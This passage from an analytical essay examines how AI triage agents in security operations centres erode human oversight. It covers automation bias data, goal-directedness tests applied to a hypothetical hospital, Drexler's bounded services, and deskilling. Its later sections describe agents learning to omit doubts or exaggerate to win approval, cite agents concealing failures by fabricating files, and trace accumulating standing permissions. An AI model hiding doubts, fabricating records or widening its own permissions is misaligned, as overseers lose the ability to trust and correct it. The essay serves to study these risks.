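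The analysts' approvals also depended on whether the agent was right. When it called an email harmless, they rejected 54% of wrong verdicts and 14% of correct ones, so their *D*, the gap between those two rates, was 0.40. For the same kinds of email, the control group called 83% of the malicious ones and 35% of the harmless ones malicious, a gap of 0.48. The verdicts apparently made analysts much less willing to call an email malicious, but only slightly worse at distinguishing malicious emails from harmless ones.

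Since analysts usually agree with "harmless" verdicts, Bono sees little benefit in showing them those emails and supports letting the agent close them alone, as the product already does. On the original emails, analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many threats per minute as the control group, and 83% of that gain came from leaving out the mail the agent had cleared.

The same results, which come from Microsoft's test of its own product, can support keeping some human review. Suppose the agent clears 1,000 emails with 95% accuracy, leaving 50 threats among them. At the rates in the experiment, analysts would catch 27 of the threats and flag 133 harmless emails. Reviewing all 1,000 emails at about 50 seconds each would take about 14 hours. That may be too long to spend on ordinary phishing, but without the review nobody would catch those 27 threats.

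Evidence that people defer to the tool can thus become an argument for removing them. If their approval adds less because they trust the tool, a company saves money by no longer asking for it. The company then gives the tool formal authority to close those emails, and cites the measured weakness of human review as the reason.

### When people reject good advice

People also ignore advice they should take. Researchers call it algorithm aversion when people prefer their own judgment to software's despite evidence that the software is better. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

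Their own experiment compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries, who were all 25 or younger and had some university education. Participants had ten seconds or less to look at an aircraft and decide from the shape of its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, which the researchers said came from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

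The public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of all trials, including those in which the advice was right, and the cadets did so in 3.9%. When the advice was wrong, the public followed it an estimated 18% of the time and the cadets 8%, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

Both groups reportedly rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the trials. That figure is probably too high, though if it were right, aversion would be far more common than automation bias. The researchers say they looked for cases where the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, but their count seems to include trials where the AI agreed. The 702 members of the public judged ten aircraft each, about 45% of those judgments came with AI advice, and half of the judgments with advice were in the easier rounds that the researchers analysed. That makes about 1,580 trials, almost the same as the 1,592 in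 the analysis. If trials with agreement were included, someone who kept a correct answer after the AI confirmed it would be counted as rejecting good advice.

The phishing experiment produced clearer, smaller figures. Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts still rejected 12% of its correct "malicious" verdicts and 14% of its correct "harmless" ones.

An earlier study by Horowitz and Kahn (2024), *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used the same aircraft task with 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI tended slightly towards aversion, people with a little experience were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those with the most experience. This resembles the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding.

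The cadets had much more experience with AI than the public, and they changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers said the adviser had been extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues think military education may have taught them to match their trust to the evidence. That would be encouraging, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that training did not reliably prevent automation bias. But the cadets also did better in the practice rounds, scoring 77% against 52%, and they took the test three years after the public did. The analysis adjusted for practice scores and AI experience, but neither predicted who would follow wrong advice. The cadets' greater resistance could have come from their training, the kind of people West Point admits or the later test date.

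It's also unclear how much of this deference is specific to machines. In the aircraft task, members of the public changed their answers about as often for a human adviser as for an AI. But in Jones and colleagues' study, students followed a language model 83% of the time and another person 65% of the time. A language model that can give arguments for its answer may be more persuasive than an adviser that only names an aircraft.

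### What analysts ask a language model

Analysts in a working security centre can choose what to ask, unlike participants in laboratory studies, where researchers decide in advance when people receive advice. Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs in the SOC*, examined 3,090 questions that 45 analysts asked GPT-4 over ten months from May 2023. The analysts worked for eSentire, which monitors other organisations' networks, and had volunteered to try the model.

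Analysts asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4% of their questions. The largest group, 31%, were requests for help with commands, often "what does this do?" Another 22% were requests to write or improve text, and 11% concerned code and search patterns. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts wanted evidence and context and kept the decisions for themselves.

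Some of the analysts also quickly stopped using the model. One gave up after two wrong answers in a row, and another after it refused a request. Two others kept using it despite errors, presumably because it was still useful.

These findings count against a simple version of the drift argument, in which analysts start asking a machine what to decide as soon as they have one. They are also consistent with practitioners' stated preferences. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports interviews with 25 people who work in or manage security centres. Most valued language models for repetitive work such as writing reports, but rejected them for core decisions such as detecting attacks and analysing incidents. Over-reliance was one of their main concerns.

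But the 4% figure measures how analysts phrased their questions, and a model can influence a verdict without anyone asking for one. An analyst might paste in a command from the clerk's laptop and ask what it does. According to Singh and colleagues, GPT-4's answers to such questions often included the command's inferred purpose, any suspicious behaviour and recommended further steps. If the answer describes the command as an attempt to log in as another user without a password, the analyst hardly needs to ask whether it is malicious. She then makes the decision based mostly on the model's reasoning.

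This shows integration passing to the tool only to a small extent. GPT-4 had no access to the centre's systems and received only what analysts pasted in. Company rules barred them from submitting confidential data. About 41% of the conversations were single questions, and most of the rest had only two or three. Analysts themselves usually chose which signals mattered and combined them. In a few longer conversations, the model explained a file and a command, assessed the threat and helped summarise the result, which is closer to integration.

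The analysts also kept the initiative, because the model did nothing until someone asked. They handed over the interpretation of individual pieces of evidence. That could still matter, because an analyst who can't read a command herself has little basis for challenging a wrong explanation of it. The researchers did not measure whether the model's answers or the analysts' decisions were correct, so it is unknown how often wrong explanations went unchallenged.

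The share of requests for verdicts may have been low partly because analysts had little reason to ask for a verdict on an incident the model couldn't access. Microsoft's attack disruption and its triage agent deliver an assembled incident or a verdict before the analyst asks for anything. Singh and colleagues' results therefore don't show that analysts would do their own integration when a product does it for them.

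When software writes an incident summary, omissions matter as much as errors. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) cites a study of 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, which found that summaries written entirely by AI often omitted critical details or contained factual errors. Summaries that analysts and AI wrote together could save effort and were more readable and consistent. An analyst who bases a decision on a summary that lacks a detail might make an error of omission without ever disagreeing with the software.

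### Experienced defenders with a tool that is usually right

No experiment described here followed professional defenders for months while measuring how often they caught a tool's mistakes. The phishing experiment tested professionals on only 25 emails each. The study at eSentire lasted ten months, but it examined the questions people asked and did not measure accuracy.

Some of the findings should still carry over. Reviews found automation bias in professionals, and the phishing experiment found it in security analysts, so expertise offers only partial protection. Divided attention should matter at least as much at work as in a laboratory, since real analysts have other alerts to handle. The asymmetry in the phishing results is also likely to persist, because a busy person is more likely to investigate something labelled "malicious" than something labelled "harmless".

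The exact percentages probably won't carry over. The students in the flight simulator had no career at stake. Jones and colleagues used a model to try to persuade people of false answers, which an ordinary security tool doesn't do unless an attacker has tampered with it. The phishing agent made far more mistakes in the experiment than it had on the original emails, which may have kept analysts alert.

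A better tool gives people fewer chances to learn when it fails. Suppose one in 1,000 of the emails a tool clears is malicious, and an analyst reviews 100 cleared emails a day. On average, she will see one mistake every ten working days. If she catches 54% of them, as analysts did in the experiment, she will discover one about every 19 working days. The mistakes she misses will look like correct verdicts, so the tool's error rate will seem to be about half what it is. She may then check less, catch fewer mistakes and trust the tool more, even before she loses any skill. Analysts who regularly learn the true outcomes could escape this cycle, and an analyst who has let a serious attack through may remain suspicious for years.

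## Whether integration and initiative amount to goals in the tools

Suppose this cycle has gone as far as it can, and the analysts at a security centre approve whatever their tools propose. The analysts have lost real authority, but it isn't obvious who or what has gained it. If the tools only follow fixed instructions, the people who wrote those instructions are in control. According to the drift argument, integration and initiative pass to the tools themselves, which may then pursue goals nobody at the centre chose.

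### What the tools do before an analyst looks

Google sells a triage agent that does much of the integration an analyst used to do. Google Cloud's technical documentation, *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent*, describes the steps. Once a customer opts in, the agent by default investigates every alert of the types it supports. It waits five minutes after each alert so it can include events that arrive late. It then looks for signs that the alert is harmless, and stops if it classifies the risk as low. Otherwise it compares files and addresses with Google's records of known threats, checks when each first appeared on the customer's network, and works out which program started which.

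The agent then looks for gaps in its findings, writes a new plan and runs more searches, several times if necessary. An investigation takes 60 seconds on average and never more than 20 minutes. The analyst receives a verdict, a confidence level, a summary and suggestions for what to examine next, and can also see the intermediate steps.

According to TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds*, Google says that the agent has investigated more than 5 million alerts and that analysts keep control of "critical, high-impact actions". On this account, the agent gathers the information that a person then acts on.

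A Microsoft agent takes more initiative. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) describes how it continuously investigates security incidents and raises new alerts when it finds gaps in the existing account of an attack. Tens of thousands of customers have the agent, which raised new alerts in about 15% of the incidents it investigated during a 120-day evaluation.

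According to customer feedback, 80.1% of these alerts were correct. That figure may be a little high because the customers saw the agent's own explanations with the alerts. In an offline test, where the researchers knew which activity was malicious, the agent scored 0.78 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines how much hidden activity a system finds with how often its alerts are correct.

At a centre with 200 incidents a day, an agent like this would raise new alerts in about 30 of them. If analysts spent 45 minutes on each, the median that Prophet Security's respondents gave for a thorough investigation, the work would take 22.5 hours, nearly a full day for three analysts. Nobody at the centre would have asked for these investigations, though most would presumably be worth making.

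Other software determines what analysts see first. Microsoft gives each incident a priority score from 0 to 100 and lists the main reasons for it. The score depends on factors including severity, how rare the alert types are and how critical the affected machines are. *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim, 2026) explains that the method adapts BM25, a formula that search engines use to rank documents against a query. Because analysts don't type a query when they open the queue, the designers had to build in a general standard of what deserves attention.

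These functions amount to agenda-setting, which is control over which questions come up, in what order and with which answers on offer.

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) cites a study of working security centres which found that language models mostly assist analysts and seldom make decisions entirely on their own. This is good evidence that people have not handed their decisions over to the models. It is weaker evidence about who sets the agenda, since a model that only assists analysts can still determine what they work on.

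### Three accounts of goal-directedness

Something can set an agenda without having a goal. For example, if a teacher calls on pupils in alphabetical order, the alphabet determines who speaks first.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that it is reasonable to attribute goals to a system if doing so helps predict what it will do, an approach he called the intentional stance. For example, a person playing against a chess program can better predict its moves by assuming that it is trying to win. Google's triage agent probably meets this standard too, because assuming that it is trying to find out whether an alert is real makes it possible to roughly predict its next search.

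However, attributing a goal to something can predict its behaviour by accident. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, give the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock does what something trying to stop the water would do, but it would do nothing different if the pipe were wider. They define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently.

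Their main example is a mouse on ice, in the middle of three squares. The mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.3. Now make the ice so slippery that the mouse goes the way it chose with probability only 0.25. Choosing left now gives the 0.7 chance, and a mouse that has learned this will switch.

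The formal criterion generalises this experiment. Each variable in the model has a mechanism, which is the rule that determines how it depends on its causes. Researchers change one mechanism at a time, let the system learn about the change and see whether its behaviour changes. An outcome counts as a goal if two things are true:

- The system still responds to changes in that outcome's mechanism after the researchers have cut off everything the outcome leads to.
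- The system stops responding once its own actions no longer affect anything.

Getting the cheese passes the test, but the mouse's position fails, because the mouse stops caring how slippery the ice is if its position doesn't affect whether it gets the cheese.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, stay closer to Dennett and turn prediction into a number. They take a possible goal and imagine decision-makers who pursue it with every degree of success, from random to perfect, each behaving as randomly as that degree of success allows. They find the one that best predicts the real system's choices and compare it with a random guess:

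goal-directedness = average log probability of the choices under the best-fitting decision-maker − average log probability under random choice.

For a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the first term is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. The second is ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. Any system scores 0 for an outcome it can't affect.

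### A test on a hospital network

A hypothetical hospital shows how to apply these accounts. An intruder has infected a computer on a ward. The hospital staff put continuity of care first, while the security tool minimises the time until the intruder can no longer reach other machines (the time to containment). The tool can propose three responses. The last column of the table gives the number of minutes in which ward staff can't see patient records, including any interruption the intruder is likely to cause.

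| Response | Minutes to containment | Expected minutes of lost access |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the whole ward's network | 1 | 90 |
| Isolate the infected computer | 3 | 25 |
| Set up a spare computer, then isolate the infected one | 15 | 5 |

The tool recommends isolating the ward, but the staff would prefer to set up the spare computer first. To find out whether the staff's priority or the tool's scoring objective controls the outcome, the hospital can replay the incident on a copy of its network. It changes only the staff's stated priority in one replay and only the tool's scoring objective in another.

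| Staff's priority | Tool minimises | Result if staff approve everything | Result if staff really decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Time to containment | Isolate the ward | Spare computer first |
| Containment | Time to containment | Isolate the ward | Isolate the ward |
| Care | Lost access | Spare computer first | Spare computer first |
| Containment | Lost access | Spare computer first | Isolate the ward |

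The actions taken depend only on the tool's objective if the staff approve everything, and only on the staff's own priority if they make the decisions themselves. A real hospital would fall somewhere in between. It could replay 100 incidents, changing the objective and the priority separately, and count how many actions each change altered.

The test is fair only if staff state their priority somewhere that could affect the tool. If they state it in a policy document that no software reads and nobody uses to configure the tool, the tool's actions won't change, but this would only show that someone forgot to change the settings.

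The test also does not show that the tool has a goal. An engineer might have written a fixed rule, "if a ward computer is infected, isolate the ward", because that was the fastest response when the hospital bought the tool. Changing the objective would then mean asking the engineer to rewrite the rule. Such a tool would be no more goal-directed than a smoke alarm, but it would produce the same results in the table.

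A third change separates these cases. Suppose new network equipment makes isolating the ward take ten minutes, but isolating one computer still takes three. Once it had the new figures, a tool that chooses actions for their effect on containment time would switch to isolating the computer, while the fixed rule would keep isolating the ward. This test applies Kenton and colleagues' criterion to the hospital, and it matches the definition of goal-directedness in the drift argument.

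Past records can't settle the question so easily. Suppose the tool had three options in each of 100 incidents, chose the fastest in 90 of them and split the other ten evenly. On MacDermott and colleagues' measure, its goal-directedness towards fast containment is

0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.05 − ln(1/3) = 0.70,

out of a possible 1.10. But if the fastest option was also the most disruptive one every time, a goal of disrupting care as much as possible would predict the choices equally well and would also score 0.70. Only incidents in which fast containment is gentle can tell these two goals apart. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure depends on the conditions in which people observe a system, and suggest that deliberately changing those conditions might distinguish true goals from spurious ones.

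The tool's objective need not be so crude. *AgentSOC* (2026) proposes a research framework that weighs security against business costs when it selects a response. The hospital could do the same by minimising

minutes to containment + *w* × minutes of lost access.

With *w* below about 0.03, the tool isolates the ward. Between 0.03 and 0.6, it isolates the infected computer, and above 0.6 it sets up the spare first. This is an improvement, but someone still has to choose *w*. A manager who picked 0.5 might think this gave patients plenty of weight, but the ward would still lose its records for an expected 25 minutes.

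### Goals that belong to the vendor

The tool may have no goal of its own and only carry out its maker's. Kenton and colleagues consider this in the case of a thermostat. If someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room got cold, so by their definition the thermostat isn't an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and the process that created it do count as an agent together. The same is true of most AI systems trained by trial and error, because they stop adapting once training ends. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

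This objection is largely right about current products. Microsoft trained its queue-ranking algorithm on anonymised real-world data, so the ranking at a given hospital presumably reflects what mattered at many other organisations. The hospital may be able to influence the score by marking its ward computers as critical, but that only makes incidents on those computers more urgent, without indicating that the computers should be treated gently.

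Customers can also change some tools directly. For example, analysts can turn their corrections of Microsoft's triage agent into lessons. Microsoft shows the analyst each lesson before she saves it and checks it for conflicts with earlier feedback. An administrator can reject the lesson later. This lets staff put their priorities into the tool, as long as they read the lessons they approve.

The hospital's staff still lose control if it passes to a vendor rather than to the tool. Unlike the tool, the vendor consists of people who can answer complaints and might lose a customer, but they are further away than the staff. If a ward loses its records because of a badly chosen objective, the ward's nurses know at once, while the vendor may see only a fast containment time.

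### Drift without an aim

It may also be that no person or program has the goal. Microsoft's triage agent has a page of performance figures, including its average time to triage an alert. A hospital manager might choose settings that reduce this time, renew the products with the shortest times and promote the head of security when the average falls. After five years the whole defence might be very good at closing alerts quickly, even though no person or program set out to put speed above everything else.

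Drexler calls tendencies like this tropisms, after the way plants grow towards light. In his 2019 report he argues that an economy of AI services would tend to preserve itself, acquire resources and improve its technology, because many local incentives lead to each of these. For instance, people keep software mainly because it is useful. He thinks treating such tendencies as the will of a superintelligent agent would be like attributing a will to an ecosystem, which may help us understand the system but doesn't make it an agent.

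The hospital could see the practical difference by forbidding the tool to isolate a whole ward. If the defence has only drifted into a habit of isolating wards, it will stop. If something in the defence is selecting actions for fast containment, it will switch to the next fastest option, such as disabling the account of everyone who works on the ward. Its permissions would allow this, and care would be disrupted almost as badly. Staff would have to keep adding prohibitions until they changed the objective.

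Drift is easier to correct when no goal is driving it, but a hospital that closes alerts too quickly will miss attacks whether or not any part of its defence has speed as a goal.

### Whether ranking is too narrow

A tool that only sorts a list can't isolate a computer or disable an account, but the order of the list affects which incidents people investigate. MacDermott and colleagues' rule that a system can't be directed at an outcome it doesn't affect therefore does not exclude the tool from having goals.

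Whether the tool has a goal depends on whether its ranking would change if the ranking's effects changed. A fixed formula that adds points for severity and rarity gives the same order whatever analysts do with it. A ranking that learns from analysts' reactions may depend on its effects, as Kenton and colleagues show with a content recommendation system.

One proposal for making such a recommender safer was to reward it for clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of actual clicks, which would seem to remove its reason to change the user's opinions. But if engineers build the model from records of how past users responded to recommendations, any change in how people respond will change the predictions, and therefore the recommendations. By Kenton and colleagues' criterion, the system could then still be influencing its users in a goal-directed way.

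The same thing could happen to a queue of incidents. Suppose a vendor trains the ranking on which incidents analysts confirm as attacks, and tired analysts confirm almost any dramatic-looking incident near the top. The next version would rank such incidents higher, and the analysts would confirm those too. If the analysts became more sceptical, the version after that would change as well. Whether any real product works like this depends on whether its training data include analysts' reactions to earlier rankings.

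The agents that plan their own searches are more clearly goal-directed than a ranking formula. When one search finds nothing, Google's agent can choose another. But its goal is to reach a verdict on one alert within 20 minutes, which the analysts also want and which closely fits Drexler's idea of a bounded task. A defence could contain thousands of such small goals without having any larger one. The fourth premise therefore requires both that the individual tools be goal-directed and that their actions serve some broader outcome, such as fast containment across the whole hospital.

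### Several bounded tools in combination

Combinations of tools could meet that requirement. Kenton and colleagues analyse actor-critic, a common machine learning design with two parts. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and its only objective is to predict accurately. The actor takes whichever action the critic rates highest. Someone who modelled the critic as the only agent would conclude that the system isn't trying to influence the world, although the two parts together clearly are.

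A hospital could assemble something similar from ordinary products. One service predicts how many minutes each response will take to contain an intruder, and another carries out the response with the shortest predicted time. When new equipment makes isolating a ward slower, the first service revises its prediction based on the next few incidents, and the second then selects a different response. The combination passes the test for goal-directedness, although one part only makes forecasts and the other only compares them.

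Vendors already connect services in roughly this way. Google Cloud's *Agentic Automation* explains that the triage agent's verdict and confidence score can drive later steps in an automated playbook. If the playbook says "when confidence is high, disable the account", the combination still follows a fixed rule. It would become goal-directed if the choice of response also depended on predictions that software kept updating from results. That would be a fairly small engineering change, and it would usually improve the defence.

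Drexler argues that a system of services isn't a utility maximiser, which limits how far this reasoning goes. He adds that a group of rational agents may even reach a result that they all like less than another possible one. If one service at the hospital kept an infected computer running to watch the intruder while another tried to isolate that computer, no single goal would predict their joint behaviour very well.

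He argues that fixed services won't collude because they can't negotiate or adapt to one another. That argument is less reassuring at the hospital, where the forecasting service and the one that acts on its forecasts don't need to negotiate, because engineers have connected them and retraining adapts them to each other.

In Drexler's model, people settle conflicts between opposed services. Suppose the hospital adds a service that warns about harm to patients. A person now sees a fast response, a gentle response and the objections to each, and chooses between them. If that person always approves the top option, the order of the list determines the response. A designer who sorted the options by containment time, perhaps only because they had to be in some order, has then given the services a common priority they did not have before.

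Empty approval can therefore weaken the separation that Drexler relies on. The services keep their different objectives, but one default settles every conflict between them the same way. A whole defence would behave like a single agent only if many such defaults all favoured the same outcome. Departments that bought different products would probably have defaults that favour different outcomes.

Drexler himself allows for this. He says that combinations of services could implement any behaviour that a unified agent could, and he expects unintended and perverse interactions between services to be routine. He calls for research on designing services that stay stable and transparent, and on using what is known about agents to recognise agent-like behaviour when it emerges. He considers it a particularly difficult problem when people deliberately build adaptive agents with open-ended goals, such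 as making as much money as possible.

### Advice that aims at acceptance

A tool could also have goals about the people who approve its proposals. If it were rewarded for winning approval, it might learn to exaggerate. Drexler argues that designers can avoid this by choosing the right thing to optimise.

Suppose the plan to set up a spare computer is worth 10 points if the staff follow it, and an honest description persuades them half the time, so the advice is worth 5 points on average. An exaggerated warning about the alternatives would persuade them 90% of the time and raise the average to 9. A system optimised for results in the world would therefore learn to exaggerate. Drexler would instead optimise the advice for the results it would have if the staff followed it. The plan would then score 10 points with either description, so exaggerating would not raise the score.

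Rubber-stamping also removes most of a tool's incentive to manipulate its operators. If they approve 97% of its proposals anyway, honest advice is already worth 9.7 points, and exaggeration could add at most 0.3. A lack of manipulation is therefore poor evidence that the operators are in charge.

Drexler's solution works for a single system whose designers want honest advice. But he warns that if vendors compete by selling advice that customers like, the most popular systems may be the most appealing rather than the most honest, just as news stories that maximise attention are often false. This requires only that customers prefer confident summaries and verdicts they seldom feel like overturning. It can happen even if no vendor intends it and no tool pursues acceptance while running.

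Security is especially vulnerable to this kind of selection because customers can judge how an explanation reads long before they can judge whether it was right. A hospital that tried two products for a month would learn which one its analysts found more convincing, but it might not learn which one missed more until a serious attack years later.

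## Dependence and whether services stay bounded

By then the hospital may be unable to manage without the product. Its analysts may have forgotten how to trace an intruder by hand, or it may no longer employ enough of them to do it. The drift argument's last premise is that such dependence makes a transfer of control hard to reverse. Dependence also challenges Drexler's safety case, which relies on services staying bounded, because people find it hard to insist on limits for something they can't do without.

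### What the bounds leave out

Suppose the hospital's triage service has these limits:

| Bound | What it limits | The triage service |
|---|---|---|
| Task | What the service produces | One verdict per alert, "attack" or "harmless" |
| Time | How long it works on a task | Ten minutes, after which it keeps no memory of the alert |
| Resources | Computing power, money and equipment | One server |
| Permissions | What it can read and change | It reads logs and writes verdicts |

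None of these limits the service's influence on human decisions, which is

influence = P(the final decision changes if the verdict changes).

The hospital could measure this by replaying 100 past alerts with the service's verdicts reversed. Suppose that in the first year, analysts read the logs themselves and change their decision in 20 of the 100 cases, so the service's influence is 0.2. Four years later, they have three times as many alerts and long experience of the service usually being right, and they change their decision in 90 cases, so its influence is 0.9. The service still produces one verdict in ten minutes on one server, and an auditor who compared it with its specification would find nothing wrong.

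Navigation apps show the same thing on a much larger scale. As the independent writer Gwern Branwen points out in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Google Maps and Waze only list routes and don't control traffic lights, but so many drivers follow the routes that the apps change the traffic, sometimes for the worse.

A blood test for a heart attack rightly has a lot of influence over what doctors do next, so high influence isn't bad in itself. Influence becomes a problem when people would no longer notice if a service's verdicts got worse. Drexler's penalties for side effects wouldn't obviously help, because a triage service is meant to get people to act on its verdicts.

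### How dependence builds up

Analysts' skills probably fade first. A hospital analyst who used to reconstruct attacks from raw logs twice a day now does it twice a year, when the tool is down for maintenance. Then three of the hospital's ten analysts leave, and the manager replaces only one because the queue is under control. The written procedure for disconnecting a ward by hand refers to equipment the hospital replaced two years ago, and the staff haven't noticed because they haven't needed the procedure.

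Some practitioners warn against cutting staff in this way. Gibson (2026), in *Security teams can give AI more room to act*, interviews Sasha Slankamenac, who leads AI work at the software company Dariel. He doesn't see AI as a way to shrink teams, because experienced people still have to decide what an agent may do, check its work and handle what it escalates. A manager can see the saving from an unfilled post this year, but the loss shows up only when the tool fails.

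If defensive tools isolate an infected machine within a minute, attacks that take an hour stop working, and the criminals who remain are the ones who can finish sooner. A hospital that switched its tool off would then face faster attackers than it did before it bought the tool. It is hard to say how much this has happened, since the hand-off times Mandiant reported fell mainly because criminals now divide their work differently.

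Exceptions can also become standing permissions. During an attack one night, the triage service identifies a stolen administrator account but can't disable it, so an engineer gives it permission to disable accounts. This stops the attack, and nobody removes the permission the next day because the hospital might need it again. After six such nights, the service has a set of permissions that no one would have approved all at once. Many Claude Code users have granted standing permissions more quickly, by writing rules that skip approval.

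Lost skills and staff make a tool harder to remove but leave its bounds where they were. Accumulated exceptions move the bounds.

### Ironies of automation and measured skill loss

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described much of this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper largely about industrial plants. Designers automate a process because they think human operators are unreliable, but they still rely on the operators to do the tasks they couldn't automate, watch the machine, and take over when it fails. Operators usually have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal running, yet they no longer get the practice they had before the process was automated.

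Bainbridge noticed that the people monitoring the automated plants of her time had once run plants by hand. The plants relied on skills that the next generation of operators would not have. She also saw that if a computer has the job because it decides faster or better than a person, a person can't check its decisions as it makes them, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human help, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

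The best-known recent measurement comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopy, a camera examination of the large bowel. They compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

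If the AI caused the whole drop, the doctors were missing adenomas in about one patient in 17 that they would have found a few months earlier. But the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. The doctors carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, against 795 in the first, so they may have been busier. Even with the AI's help, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, which was also below the earlier rate. This suggests that heavier workloads or different patients played some part. Three months is also a very short time to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have picked up a habit of waiting for the software to highlight something, which they could perhaps drop again.

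Pilots seem to lose some skills much faster than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising failed instruments. The study was small, but the pattern is a bad sign for security centres. An analyst will probably always remember how to isolate a laptop, but newer tools take over integration, which is the equivalent of flying without the map.

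### Does overseeing agents weaken the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and sum up their thesis as "oversight degrades the overseer". A person using an agent has to do their own work while supervising the agent. The agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them, so the person takes shortcuts. Experienced developers, for instance, treat an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests. These shortcuts save effort but give people less practice at the analysis that supervision requires. People who use agents for work that is new to them may never learn to do that work well enough to judge the agent's output.

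This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Much of the research Mitchell and colleagues cite is about people who used AI to do a task. One study, for example, found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but someone could get worse at writing essays and still be a good judge of them. Experienced Claude Code users also interrupted the agent more often than beginners did, which may count against the claim.

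Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop through training. Developers often train models on human feedback and judge deployed agents by measures such as how often users disapprove. Suppose a reviewer approves 80% of proposals when she is alert, whether or not they list the agent's doubts. When she is tired, she approves 90% of the proposals that list no doubts and 70% of those that do, because she would have to check each doubt. If the developer treats her approvals as a sign of quality, training on the answers she gives when tired will teach the agent to leave out its doubts. Reviewers will then approve the next version's proposals more readily, with less information for judging them.

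This loop can arise without anyone intending it. It should be weaker when a reviewer approves everything, because uniform approval provides no training signal. It is strongest when reviewers still refuse some proposals but for the wrong reasons. Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a risk and do not measure it in a real product. They also raise the possibility that an agent able to predict what its overseer won't inspect could let its failures happen there. They cite research in which agents concealed failures, for example by fabricating files.

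The paper answers three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions within a long plan already under way. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The interruptions by experienced Claude Code users suggest that people do adapt somewhat, but don't show that they adapt enough.

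Another objection is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. According to the paper, this is partly right, but an explanation only helps someone who still has the attention and knowledge to question it.

The last objection is that well-aligned models won't need much oversight. Mitchell and colleagues think this assumes progress that no one has demonstrated, and that training on the preferences of tired reviewers could make things worse. They also note that developers increasingly replace human feedback with feedback from AI models, which they see as another reason to doubt that human feedback will keep models aligned. But this shift would also weaken the feedback loop they describe, because fewer approvals from tired reviewers would reach training.

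### The price of switching off

Suppose a company faces 120 serious attacks a year, and each successful one costs it $100,000. Its flawed security tool lets 24 attacks through and wrongly isolates enough machines to cost another $1.6 million in interruptions. Without the tool, a full team of analysts would stop 84 attacks and hardly ever isolate a machine by mistake. A team with half the capacity would stop 42.

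| Choice | Successful attacks | Cost of attacks | Cost of wrong isolations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the tool | 24 | $2.4m | $1.6m | $4.0m |
| Switch it off with full manual capacity | 36 | $3.6m | about $0 | $3.6m |
| Switch it off with half the capacity | 78 | $7.8m | about $0 | $7.8m |

With a full team, the company would save $0.4 million a year by switching the tool off. Once the company's manual capacity has halved, switching off would cost an extra $3.8 million a year, even though the tool is no better than before. The tool would then have to get much worse, letting through more than 62 attacks a year (over half of them), before the company did better without it.

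If the company switched the tool off and rebuilt its own capacity steadily over a year, it would stop an average of 63 attacks in that year and lose $5.7 million, $1.7 million more than with the tool. It would then save $0.4 million a year, so it would take more than four years to recover the extra loss, even if hiring and training cost nothing. A manager whose bosses look at each year's results would be unlikely to switch the tool off.

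Faster attacks could make the company just as dependent on the tool even if its analysts lost no skill. If attacks sped up so much that even the full team could stop only 60 by hand, switching the tool off would cost $6.0 million a year. Keeping up the analysts' skills would not prevent this kind of dependence.

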